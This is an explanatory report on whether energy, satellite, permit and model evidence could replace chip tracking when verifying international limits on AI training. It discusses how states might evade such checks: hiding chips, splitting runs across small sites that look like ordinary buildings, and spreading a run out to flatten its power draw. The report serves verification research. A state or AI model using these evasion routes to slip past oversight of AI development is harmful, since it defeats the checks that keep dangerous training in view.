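# Whether energy, facility and model evidence can replace chip-based verification of AI agreements

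## What AI chips let a verifier check, and why that may not last

AI companies train their most capable models in data centers that hold thousands of AI chips, processors specialized for the arithmetic that training requires. A cluster's size is usually measured in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match its speed. The size of a training run is commonly measured by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. The first argument in the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) for checking AI developers through their hardware is that AI's reliance on this computing power is set to grow as systems take on a wider range of tasks.

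Rules can therefore limit AI by setting a compute threshold, an amount of compute above which they forbid or regulate a training run. The European Union's AI Act already sets one at 10²⁵ FLOP and presumes that general-purpose models trained with more compute than that pose systemic risk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further and proposes a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the scale of training and verify the cap by tracking AI chips and checking what they run.

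Governments that sign an AI agreement would not take each other's word that they were complying, so they would need verification, which means checking that each party does what it promised. Most proposals for verifying AI agreements are chip-based, meaning they depend on knowing how many AI chips exist, where they are and what they run. If chips become harder to track, other evidence of AI development would remain, including buildings, electricity use, cooling equipment and finished models. How far that evidence could replace chip-based checks depends on what chips let a verifier check.

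### What a verifier has to establish

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide the verifier's job into four subgoals. The first two concern computing that a party has declared to the verifier. Subgoal 1A is to confirm that the declared models and their outputs were produced as the party claims. Subgoal 1B is to confirm that the declared models, data and code have the properties the rules require, such as a score below some limit on a test of dangerous abilities. The other two concern undeclared computing. Subgoal 2A is to confirm that the declared work accounts for everything the known data centers do, so that no unreported run uses their spare capacity. Subgoal 2B is to confirm that no party has hidden data centers, or large scattered collections of chips, that could support a violation. The scheme covers only activity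 that uses thousands of chips for months at a time.

A failure at 2B undoes the rest. Perfect knowledge of the declared sites is worth little if a comparable amount of computing sits somewhere else, and this is where chips help most, because a verifier can start at the factory and subtract:

hidden chips ≤ chips made − chips located − chips destroyed

The result is only a ceiling, and it says nothing about where the missing chips are. But it exists before anyone has trained anything on them, and it turns into a ceiling on training:

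training compute = chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × time

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the number format common in training. If a run achieves 40 percent of that, 5,000 missing chips could do about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, which is over the European threshold.

Subtraction requires the verifier to keep track of the chips it has located. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe two ways to do this. Inspectors can visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave, which could begin as soon as the host country lets them in. Alternatively, each chip can reply to signals from a network of servers around the world, and the delay limits how far away it can be. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within one millisecond means the chip is at most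 150 kilometers from the server. With this method, the host country avoids inspections and may reveal only each chip's rough location. But the method works only if a secret key inside each chip stays secret, and current chips probably need better protection against a state trying to extract it.

For known sites, the useful evidence is a record of what the chips did. The operator keeps this record, the verifier re-runs part of the work in a facility both sides trust, and the operator then has to show that the unverified chip-hours are too few for a violation. For example, 10,000 H100s running for a 30-day month produce 7.2 million chip-hours. If the verifier confirms 95 percent of them, 360,000 remain, enough for about 5 × 10²³ FLOP at the same 40 percent utilization. That is a twentieth of the European threshold, so one site would easily pass for the month, but twenty such sites together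 would not. Scher and Thiergart call the argument from leftover chip-hours "non-trivial" for most ways of classifying what chips do, and the arithmetic suggests this is because small errors add up across sites and months.

The record helps with both 1A and 2A because it ties a particular model to particular work. Chips help much less with 1B. Determining whether a model has a forbidden ability requires capability evaluations, which test what the finished model can do, and the science of these evaluations is young. The hardware can add a protected computing mode in which both sides approve the code, so that a verifier can confirm that the model being tested is the one the developer trained or deployed.

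None of this is a working system yet, so comparing chip records with their possible substitutes partly means comparing two sets of plans. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification and argue that any one of them could verify compliance alone if states built it fully. One layer uses security features inside the chip, a second uses taps on the network that connects chips, and a third uses external sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence services. These personnel layers need little preparation, but it is unclear how effective they would be. The hardware layers will probably remain open to circumvention until research makes substantial progress.

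### A narrow supply chain

Counting AI chips at the factory is plausible because so few factories make them. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) lists Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China among the few companies able to design AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China among those able to manufacture them. A few companies also dominate related steps in production. One Dutch company, ASML, sells the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor, and TSMC does much of the advanced packaging that joins the two.

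The AI chip supply chain has several chokepoints where a verifier can count. Each AI chip model is packaged with a known number of memory stacks, so a verifier can check the reported number of chips against memory shipments. Relying on these chokepoints also means that a deal between the United States and China needs help from Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. The chokepoints do not all cover the same chips. Export controls keep the newest lithography machines out of China, so the Chinese chipmaker SMIC uses older ones, and a count of extreme-ultraviolet machines would miss its output.

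Plan A, a proposal that the nonprofit AI Futures Project released in July 2026, would have the United States and China jointly control the supply of new chips, trace existing ones through customer records, and move them all into data centers that both sides audit. An introduction to the plan on Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, reports an estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips.

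Astral Codex Ten's remaining 1.5 percent is a share of China's own chips, while the plan's supplement on covert projects gives a share of the world's AI computing. A commenter under *Additional research for Plan A*, a follow-up post from the project, quotes the supplement's estimate that a competent Chinese effort begun a year before the deal could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's total (an 80 percent interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The commenter puts the median at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The scenario has the United States well ahead in computing, so China holds less than half of the total, and 1.4 percent of the world's computing would be more than 2.8 percent of China's.

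The remainder is large in absolute terms. At 40 percent of peak speed, 1.5 million H100s would perform about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a year, nearly two thousand times the European threshold. A reply in the same thread notes that the 1.5 million figure doesn't allow for later detection, and the post says its team had differing intuitions about covert projects and remains substantially uncertain. Still, even an optimistic chip count leaves room for a serious violation, and counting chips is useful because it keeps the violator far behind everyone else.

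### How the checks could weaken

The subtraction fails if the verifier doesn't know how many chips were made. As long as every factory able to make them is in a participating country, the verifier knows the total to within a margin of error. An independent producer outside the agreement adds chips for which there is no reported total. Scher and Thiergart point out that export controls, conversely, make verification easier to organize by concentrating AI computing in few countries, so fewer governments have to take part for the regime to work.

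When a dangerous model takes less compute to train, smaller errors in the chip count matter, even if the count is as accurate as before. If better training methods cut the requirement tenfold, a run that took 5,000 chips for 100 days would take 500 chips for the same period, so the verifier would have to account for the world's chips ten times more precisely to rule it out. Faster chips reduce the number further. Astral Codex Ten considers the extreme case, in which someone can train a dangerous AI on academic-grade hardware, and concludes that agreements between parties who do not trust each other would then become impossible, since anyone might be hiding a few scattered supercomputers.

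Developers may also learn to spread one training run over many sites. This would not affect the factory count, but it would weaken the next step, in which the verifier sets aside facilities too small to matter. Scher and Thiergart expect that large runs would stay in a few large data centers if no rule limited them, but that a state breaking a rule would have reason to divide the work, perhaps among groups of about 5,000 chips. Inspectors would then have to watch fairly small data centers. Scher and Thiergart consider a cap on the data that can flow in and out of a group of chips a promising remedy. A block of 128 chips might have fast internal links and a slow link to the outside, fast enough for the text that a finished model sends to its users but too slow for the constant exchange of updates that joint training needs.

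How soon any of this will happen is uncertain, and one published estimate is not supported by its cited source. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a short web summary, reports that the plan "assumes 10-year window before untrackable compute becomes feasible", but the claim does not appear in the Astral Codex Ten post it links to. The post instead estimates that a covert project using the hidden 1.5 percent of computing would need "somewhere north of a decade" to bring about an intelligence explosion, a runaway improvement of AI by AI, and gain a decisive advantage. It treats training on academic-grade hardware as a separate risk, which it estimates is a few decades away, without giving a calculation.

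The AI Futures Project's official announcement, *AI 2040*, gives no window for untrackable compute either. It says the plan delays superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, who worked on the plan, told Axios' *First look* that development should take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. A passage of the scenario reproduced in hardlyworking1's *Executive summary* warns that a complete pause on more capable AI could collapse "within a decade or so", but that figure is about how long governments would keep a deal. The ten-year assumption about untrackable compute appears to conflate these figures and should not be relied on.

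Some readers of the plan also asked why a covert project would need more than ten years to do what an open race would finish in about one, when the plan would let it see nearly every algorithmic advance made in the open. The defense is that the covert project would have very few chips. One branch of the scenario gives it about 500,000 H100-equivalents, in a world that has around 200 million at the start of 2029. The plan also has the open projects advance more by adding chips than by improving methods, since algorithms spread to covert projects but compute doesn't, as a reply under *Additional research for Plan A* argues. This is a reasonable answer, but it means the ten-year estimate depends on successful chip tracking and gets shorter if more chips escape the count.

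### The case for substitutes, and the case against

The hope that other evidence could take over from chips amounts to this argument:

1. To enforce a limit on training, a verifier must know how much AI computing each party has and what the party does with it.
2. Chips are the best source of that knowledge at present, and they may become a worse one.
3. Large-scale AI will go on needing power, cooling and buildings, and it will go on producing a model that others can test.
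4. Therefore a verifier can get from these signs what it can no longer get from chips.

Critics can accept the premises and still reject the conclusion. A large data center uses a lot of electricity, but so do aluminum smelters and data centers that stream films. These signs are noisier than a chip count, and a determined state may find them easier to disguise. The most informative of them, the finished model, is available only after training ends. The third premise is also weak because it depends on the word "large-scale". A model that needs less compute also needs less power and supporting infrastructure, so lower compute needs, one of the causes that weaken chip-based checks, weaken the alternatives too.

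The literature on verification leans toward the critics. Baker and colleagues class satellite images and open-source information among "less robust mechanisms" that can supplement the six layers. But one of those layers uses sensors outside the chip, including power meters, so the critics' objection does not apply to every use of physical evidence. Scher and Thiergart think it would probably be difficult to classify what chips are doing from their power consumption when the adversary is a well-resourced state. They add that it could work if inspectors had temporary access to the code, which would give them correctly labeled examples from the site they are monitoring.

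Scher and Thiergart would both track chips and look for secret data centers, but they expect tracking chips to be more reliable. The chip supply chain is narrow and well suited to monitoring, while covert data centers may be hard to detect. Chips are also closer to what an agreement regulates, which is AI activity rather than construction. Advances in distributed training will also let many data centers act as one, so there may be no single conspicuous building to find.

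Some of these reasons will last longer than others. The supply chain is narrow now, but that argument weakens with each new independent producer. The judgment that covert sites are hard to detect dates from 2024 and could change as people study satellite images and power data. The close link between chips and AI activity seems likely to last. Even with ten times as many chip factories, an AI chip would be better evidence of AI than a warehouse with a large grid connection. Distributed training complicates both tracking chips and searching for buildings, but it is worse for the search, because there is no longer a large building to find, whereas somebody still made and sold the chips.

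A substitute for chip records would have to meet the four subgoals despite an opponent who wants it to fail, which suggests five tests.

1. Does it find undeclared sites? A factory count reveals that chips are missing and leaves the verifier to look for them. Evidence that points to a place would add something the count lacks. Evidence that works only inside a declared data center cannot meet subgoal 2B at all.
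2. Does it tell AI from other activity? The false-alarm rate, the share of innocent cases that a method flags as violations, matters as much here as the share of violations it catches. Ordinary industry is far more common than secret AI training, and each false alarm costs an inspection or a diplomatic quarrel.
3. Does it measure the amount of training? Agreements with a compute threshold turn on a number. Proof that a site runs AI chips does not establish whether a run there reached 10²⁴ FLOP or 10²⁶.
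4. Does it arrive in time? Chip counts exist before training and records of use accumulate during it, so the other parties can still object, inspect or respond in kind. After-the-fact evidence, which appears only once the run is complete, can support punishment but comes too late to stop the model from existing.
5. Does it survive deliberate disguise? Baker and colleagues ask that verification work even against states determined to conceal a violation. A method that performs well on cooperative companies has not yet met that standard, and the cost of defeating it, in money, delay and lost efficiency, belongs in the assessment alongside its accuracy.

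## Satellite images, permits and construction records

A chip count can show that chips are missing, but the verifier still has to find them. Buildings stay in one place, and a state can photograph them from orbit. Satellite imagery is one of what arms-control specialists call national technical means, the methods a state can use to observe another without its consent.

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, runs the most developed public effort of this kind. It keeps an open catalog of large AI data centers and estimates the power and computing capacity of each. Epoch built the catalog to inform the public and mostly studies companies that announce their projects, so its record shows how much people can learn from open sources when the owner isn't hiding.

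### From cooling equipment to chips

The team usually first learns of a site from the news, a company announcement, a commercial database or social media. It learned from The New York Times about Amazon data centers in Mississippi. The researchers knew only that some were in Madison County, so they looked through images of the county, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and compared the buildings there with an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana. They also find some sites by accident, as when they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in an Ohio business park.

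The researchers then check that the building is an AI data center by looking for a combination of cooling units with fans, outdoors or on the roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Cooling is the most useful of the three, as Epoch researcher Jean-Stanislas Denain explained in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, because they can use it to estimate power, and then use power to estimate computing and cost.

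An unusual amount of outdoor cooling equipment for the size of a building is a clue that it holds AI chips. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, one cabinet of recent Nvidia chips draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a cabinet in an ordinary data center. Fans and air conditioning cannot remove that much heat from so small a space, so liquid carries it to large equipment outside. This partly answers Scher and Thiergart, who think satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other data centers. The answer is only partial because an ordinary data center that uses the same electricity has to shed the same heat, so the total amount of cooling doesn't show which kind it is.

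Epoch then counts the cooling units and estimates their capacity. Its statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, relates a unit's capacity to features visible from above, such as the number and diameter of its fans. At Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch's image of one building shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, for which the model gives a total of 210.5 megawatts (MW) of cooling. A permit document states that the towers can handle 144,480 gallons of water a minute, which converts to a similar figure, about 212 MW.

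Two formulas then lead from cooling to chips:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server and IT overhead)

IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment can draw. The cooling overhead accounts for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. The overhead in the second formula accounts for everything in the computer halls besides the AI chips. For Nvidia chips, Epoch calculates the server part of this second overhead from data sheets, and for other servers it uses a combined factor of 1.74.

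The Omaha numbers fit less well at this stage. Epoch says that cooling capacity lies between a site's IT power and its total power, and it normally assumes that total power is 1.2 times IT power for companies like Google. A building with 210.5 MW of cooling should therefore have at least 175 MW of IT power. Yet Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, the catalog's page on the site, lists each building at 79 MW. Assuming that both pages describe the same campus, as the names suggest, the towers have more than twice the capacity that the formula implies. Neither page explains the gap. Google may have installed spare towers or may run them well below their rating, but either way the permit confirms the size of the towers, not the load they serve.

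Epoch calls its estimates "near-perfect" in the two cases where it learned a site's true cooling capacity, but those cases test only the first step. Product specifications suggest that a unit's real capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it. Where Epoch had some other reference value, such as a power estimate from a known number of chips, the model's results fell between 77 and 118 percent of it. Epoch also estimates that 80 percent of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. However, Epoch notes in a footnote that it tuned the model on the same reference data after initially finding larger errors, so accuracy at new sites could be worse.

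Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. Epoch's first estimate for a building at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin was 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for its size. The team had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

The last step, from power to computing, depends least on the images. Epoch cannot see the chips, so unless the owner discloses them it infers their type from separate estimates of which company owns which chips, assuming that a chip enters service about three months after its sale. For Omaha it assumes a mix of four versions of Google's own AI chip, the TPU. The catalog's figures for the site, building by building, work out as follows:

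| Building | Start of operation | IT power | Computing added, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 79 MW | 111,000 |
| 4 | January 2028 (forecast) | 79 MW | 304,000 |
| 5 | July 2028 (forecast) | 79 MW | 401,000 |

The power is the same in every row, and the computing capacity rises tenfold only because of Epoch's assumptions about the chips inside. A verifier without chip records could still estimate Building 3's power, but would have little basis for choosing between 40,000 and 111,000 H100-equivalents. Converting power to computing capacity therefore depends on the chip evidence that the building evidence is supposed to replace.

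The uncertainty may not matter much for a site this large. The three finished buildings hold an estimated 199,000 H100-equivalents, which would pass the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about a day and a half at 40 percent of peak speed. With half as many, it would take about three days. The images therefore show that the site could break almost any proposed limit, but not whether it has. They also don't reliably identify the user. The catalog names Google DeepMind but marks the entry "speculative".

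### What permits add, and who files them

Permits fill some of the gaps. Data centers in the United States normally need an air quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application lists how many there are and how much power each can supply. Some applications also include blueprints or the number of planned buildings. Backup capacity often matches a site's peak demand, but some sites have much less, and Epoch finds this increasingly common among the largest sites. Epoch therefore compares several sources where it can. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six sources gave figures between 139 and 190 MW per building, and Epoch settled on 147 MW.

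However, permits describe plans, which can change. The developer Crusoe cut its Goodnight data center in Texas from seven buildings to perhaps three or four, and Microsoft paused the second phase of Fairwater. Rules on publishing permits also vary within the United States, and even more between countries. This makes permits seriously weak evidence for an agreement between rivals, because the government under suspicion would decide which ones to publish.

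An agreement could instead make such records compulsory. Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing the International Atomic Energy Agency's method of design information verification, with inspectors checking that declared data centers contain no hidden rooms for undeclared computing. They also suggest using documents from the suppliers of data center components. Design checks require a filed plan to compare with the building, so supplier documents are more promising for undeclared facilities.

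### How much of the world's AI computing the catalog covers

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) launched the catalog in November 2025 with 13 American sites. They held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers had delivered worldwide, a share Epoch rounded to 15 percent. The catalog has since grown to 96 data centers with 15.1 gigawatts of IT power, and Epoch AI now puts its coverage at 46 percent of global AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 30 to 79. (Its page dates the estimate December 3, 2026, presumably a misprint, since that date is still to come as of early October.)

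The 46 percent figure depends on which sites Epoch chose to document, so it doesn't measure the share of AI data centers that satellites can find. Epoch put the largest sites first, used a lower threshold for sites outside the United States to balance the coverage, and mostly left out data centers that opened before 2024. Many of the missing sites may be easy to see in satellite images. Most of the sites in the catalog were first identified through a news report or an announcement, so their inclusion doesn't show that a search of images alone would have found them. Epoch warns that some data centers will be too obscure for any news report or database to mention, and that the many sites under 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing.

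To calculate the percentage, Epoch also needs the world's total AI computing, which it gets from its own database of chip sales. Without a chip count, no one could say what share of that total the 96 data centers hold.

The cooling model doesn't work for Amazon's standard data center, which has no obvious fans outside yet can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own AI processor. Epoch expects the design to become less practical as chips draw more power in less space. For now, Epoch recognizes these buildings partly by their standard design, which is how it identified the ones in Mississippi, but an undeclared site would not have to follow a known design.

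### Checking what companies say

Satellite images have worked better when the verifier already knew where to look. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of two sites with public claims about them. Its author is a trained imagery analyst who also contributed to Epoch's catalog.

At the first site, in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, the developer Khazna Data Centers announced on October 15, 2024 that it had broken ground on a 100 MW facility. A free satellite image from the day before shows the outline of the site and disturbed soil, which is consistent with the announcement. On April 21, 2025 Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image from April 3 shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion around August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel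 structures". It had also first promised that the facility would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, which the images show was unrealistic. Its April statement gave December 2026 for the first phase.

The second site is Colossus, the data center that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee. Permits covered 15 temporary gas turbines there, but aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra ones, and a satellite image from October shows 12. This closely resembles treaty verification, with a numerical limit, an independent count and a correction. However, the decisive photographs came from an airplane hired for the purpose, and a state can refuse access to its airspace. The author thinks satellite images could have supported the same count.

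Colossus also shows how rough the power estimates can be. Epoch's calculations for the site range from about 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published figure of 300 MW.

The study concludes that optical images work well for tracking construction but poorly for finding data centers from scratch. Large data centers can look too generic to identify, and recent high-resolution images are expensive. At the study's lowest quoted price, about $15 per square kilometer, imaging a country the size of China once would cost more than $140 million. A state with its own satellites would not pay that price, but it would still need analysts or software to examine the images.

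Optical images also show little once a site is finished, apart from cars in the parking lot. Thermal images might show whether the site is running, because a working data center gives off heat. Scher and Thiergart expect a data center in use to stay within a narrow temperature range all day, because the chips and their cooling run constantly. The satellite company SatVu launched a thermal satellite in March 2026 that can distinguish features 3.5 meters across. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* claims that such images can show a data center starting up days or weeks before any public announcement. That is a vendor's pitch to investors, and the Federation of American Scientists study still lists thermal imagery as a subject for future research. Even if thermal imaging works as advertised, heat alone would not show whether a data center is training a model or answering users'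 questions.

### Small data centers look like ordinary buildings

Finding unknown sites across a whole country would require software. The Federation of American Scientists study calls automated detection "primarily conceptual", but the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer had already built an image classifier for data centers in 2025. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the classifier found every facility above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four below 10 MW, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW.

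Koopmanschap and Barten explain the result by the cooling equipment that each size of facility needs:

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Where else it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Tall cooling towers on the ground, or large water-cooled chillers | Very large buildings: 43% of US commercial buildings above 18,500 m² have a cooling tower, against 3% of the rest |
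| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on a pad or roof | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and mid-size offices |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning condensers beside a 12-meter container | 43% of US commercial buildings have comparable units |

A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square meters, so a row of cooling towers looks out of place next to such a small building. Smaller facilities have only exterior features that a supermarket might also have.

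The explanation is plausible, but there is very little evidence for the 10 MW threshold. A classifier that could find half of all small data centers would still miss four in a row about one time in sixteen. Koopmanschap and Barten don't give the classifier's false-alarm rate or say how many large facilities the sample contained, and a perfect score on those facilities would mean much less if there were eight of them than if there were eighty. They acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on this single analysis, and that more effort, or an intelligence agency's better tools, might find smaller sites. The figure could also be too low, since Amazon's buildings without visible fans are probably well above that size. The sample also provides no evidence about facilities that an owner disguises or puts underground.

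If the line is roughly right, satellite images could miss training runs that the stricter proposals would ban. At 40 percent of peak speed, 10,000 H100s need about 29 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, and 1,000 need most of a year. But the draft treaty to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, according to Koopmanschap and Barten's summary. A site with 1,000 H100s could reach that limit in about 29 days while looking like a supermarket from above.

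### What false alarms would cost

A search also has to produce few false alarms. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a country has 500,000 buildings that could house a data center, and five of them are undeclared AI sites. A classifier with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent would wrongly flag about 5,000 buildings. Even if it also caught all five real sites, only about one in a thousand flagged buildings would be a violation. Reducing the false alarms to five would require a rate of 0.001 percent.

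Baker and colleagues expect satellite images to work best in combination with inspections of suspect sites, but no government is likely to accept 5,000 foreign inspections on its soil. A second test could first shorten the list of sites. If it also had a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, and its errors were independent of the first test's, about 50 innocent buildings would remain. Koopmanschap and Barten propose electricity records as the second test and call the two sources independent. That seems optimistic, because a cold-storage warehouse has conspicuous cooling that also draws power day and night, so both tests could flag it for the same reason.

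The problem is much smaller for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim, who put the world's data centers larger than 10 MW at somewhere between 335 and 1,325, compared with 10,000 to 30,000 for all sites larger than 0.1 MW. The first range is probably too low, because it misses many Chinese and private company sites and more have been built since. But a verifier could examine even a few thousand large data centers one at a time.

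### Construction as early warning

The main strength of this evidence is that it can reveal a data center before anyone can train a model there, because construction is slow and visible. At Omaha, land clearing began in November 2021 and the first building opened in April 2024. The third building took about a year and eight months from its foundations to its opening, which Epoch believes was around the end of June 2026. Across the sites in Epoch's first catalog, it took 1 to 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to one gigawatt of total power. Low-resolution satellite images are available roughly every three days, clouds permitting, so a verifier would rarely notice the start of a large project more than a few weeks late.

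Some builders are much faster. xAI reportedly built the first Colossus cluster in 122 days, after hearing it would take two years. A government in a hurry might match that, which would cut the warning time to about four months.

The warning is also shorter when the verifier doesn't already suspect the site, because cleared land and a steel frame could become a warehouse. In the sequence that the Federation of American Scientists study describes, the equipment that marks a building as a data center, such as cooling and substations, comes after the roof and walls, just before the site starts up. At Omaha, Epoch saw the first three cooling towers at Building 2 less than four months before its estimated opening. At Building 3, two towers had their fans about eight months before. For an unknown site, four to eight months is a more realistic warning than two years. It would still come before training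 begins, and a large training run takes further weeks or months.

Forecasts of when a site will open are less dependable. In November 2025 Epoch expected five American data centers to pass one gigawatt of total power by July 2026. According to its current figures, Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana and xAI's Colossus 2 are above that level and Stargate Abilene is close to it. Meta's Prometheus, which Epoch expected to pass one gigawatt in May, isn't among the five largest sites in the catalog, the smallest of which has only 473 MW of IT power. Either construction was delayed or Epoch has revised its estimate.

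Even past opening dates are often inferred. Epoch assumes, unless it has better evidence, that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, or later if the cooling or power equipment isn't ready. An error of a month or two could mean that a verifier learns of a site after a training run there has already started.

Evidence of construction can reveal a new data center but may miss later increases in its computing capacity. If the owner replaces the chips with newer ones that draw the same power, the cooling equipment outside can stay unchanged. Epoch estimates that Omaha's third building does nearly three times as much computing as its first on the same 79 MW, so new chips could almost triple the first building's capacity without any construction visible to satellites.

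## Electricity use as a sign of undeclared computing

A satellite image shows what equipment a site has, but not how heavily it is used. Electricity records give a better indication of use. A building full of AI chips may look like a warehouse from above but draw as much power as a town, day and night, and the power supplier usually records how much.

Koopmanschap and Barten say a verifier would look for a load that is high, continuous and nearly flat over the day. Most commercial buildings use far more power during working hours than at night. One measure of flatness is the load factor, a customer's average load divided by its peak. For example, an office complex that peaks at 10 MW in the afternoon and averages 5 MW would have a load factor of 0.5, while a data center that stays between 9 and 10 MW would have a load factor of about 0.95. The verifier would list every customer above a certain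 size with a high load factor, cross off the declared data centers and the factories whose output explains their power use, and ask to inspect the rest.

This search needs readings from throughout the day, because a monthly bill gives only the total. The cutoff also needs some tolerance, because one strict enough to exclude most factories might exclude some data centers too. Epoch AI reports that the AI data centers in its catalog typically average 60 to 80 percent of their capacity because of idle time and maintenance.

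### Who holds the records

The utility that supplies a site holds its meter readings. In the United States, many companies hold these records, while in China two state-owned companies run most of the grid. A foreign verifier has no right to see the records unless an agreement grants it, and the government under suspicion would control their release, as it would with permits. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore list utility cooperation as a requirement for power monitoring.

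A state could monitor another state's electricity use without its consent. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) counts energy monitoring among national technical means, because a state could obtain grid data through espionage or measure grid activity with its own devices. But stolen records may cover only one region for one year, which is less complete than the coverage from satellites that repeatedly pass over the whole country.

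The precedent Wasil and colleagues cite also doesn't transfer well to detecting a single data center. Economists have compared China's reported growth with its energy consumption and suggested that the growth figures were exaggerated. That comparison uses national totals, which are too large to reveal one site. Pilz and Heim (2023), in *Compute at Scale*, estimate that the world's data centers consume about 45 gigawatts (GW), and a hidden 14 MW site would add 0.03 percent to that. Wasil and colleagues caution that coarse measurements may catch only large violations.

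Electricity data is much easier to get when the state consents. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* expects states to share it more readily than other intelligence because it is less sensitive. That seems right for a declared site, but less so for a full list of a country's continuous loads, which would include military ones. Scher and Thiergart point out that a requirement to report every medium-sized data center would cover sites that run a government's classified networks, and a complete set of meter readings would expose the same sites.

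A government could also edit the records before handing them over, but the verifier can check the largest sites independently using satellite images. The draft treaty notes that public images already show the transmission lines that feed aluminum smelters and desalination plants. Burying a line would take a long time, and the digging would be visible. However, this argument is about data centers with hundreds of thousands of chips and is much weaker for a site that draws 14 MW.

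The treaty's commentary rates power monitoring as very useful for checking other countries' clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, but only somewhat useful for a government searching its own territory. The domestic rating is presumably lower because a government has better tools at home, such as sales records and inspections it can order itself, even though it can also get utility records far more easily there than abroad. These ratings are judgments that no one has tested.

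### From power to training compute

The training formula from the chip count also works with power, once the verifier divides the load by the power that each chip needs:

training compute = (load ÷ power per chip) × peak speed × share of peak achieved × time

Each term requires an assumption:

- **Peak speed and share of peak achieved:** 10¹⁵ operations per second for an H100, and 40 percent, as in the earlier examples.
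- **Power per chip:** 1.4 kilowatts (kW). The chip itself draws up to 700 watts. Epoch AI multiplies this by 1.82 to include the rest of the server, the network and storage, which gives 1.27 kW. Cooling and other losses add about a tenth at an efficient site.
- **Time:** 30 days without interruption, or about 2.6 million seconds.

A run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 30 days needs 3.9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. Each H100 delivers 4 × 10¹⁴, so the run takes about 1,000 of them, which draw about 1.4 MW. Over the same period, the power needed rises in proportion to the compute, so a run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs about 14 MW, 10²⁶ needs about 140 MW, and 10²⁷ needs about 1.4 GW.

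Under the same assumptions, 10²⁴ FLOP takes about one gigawatt-hour, however long the run lasts. A violator who spreads a run over a year instead of a month cuts the load to a twelfth, so 10²⁵ FLOP draws only about 1.1 MW. The run finishes eleven months later but uses the same total electricity. A verifier should therefore look at energy use over a long period as well as the load on a given day.

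The result depends on the assumed power and speed of each chip. Epoch finds that an AI facility's total power capacity is 20 to 50 percent higher than that of its computing equipment, which would raise the figure per chip to 1.5–1.9 kW. Estimates of speed differ more. According to the draft treaty's commentary, 10,000 H100-equivalents reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 1.2 days, which implies that each chip actually achieves 10¹⁵ operations per second. This is plausible for training in an 8-bit number format, in which an H100 is about twice as fast. At that speed, reaching 10²⁴ FLOP in a month would take fewer than 400 H100s and about 0.5 MW.

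In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) explain that the energy per operation depends on the number format and other settings that the operator controls, so a site's power draw sets only a loose limit on its computing. A site that draws 14 MW for a month may have trained a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, or with more than twice that, or it may have streamed films. The load gives a rough upper limit on training but doesn't show that any took place.

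### Which limits power data could police

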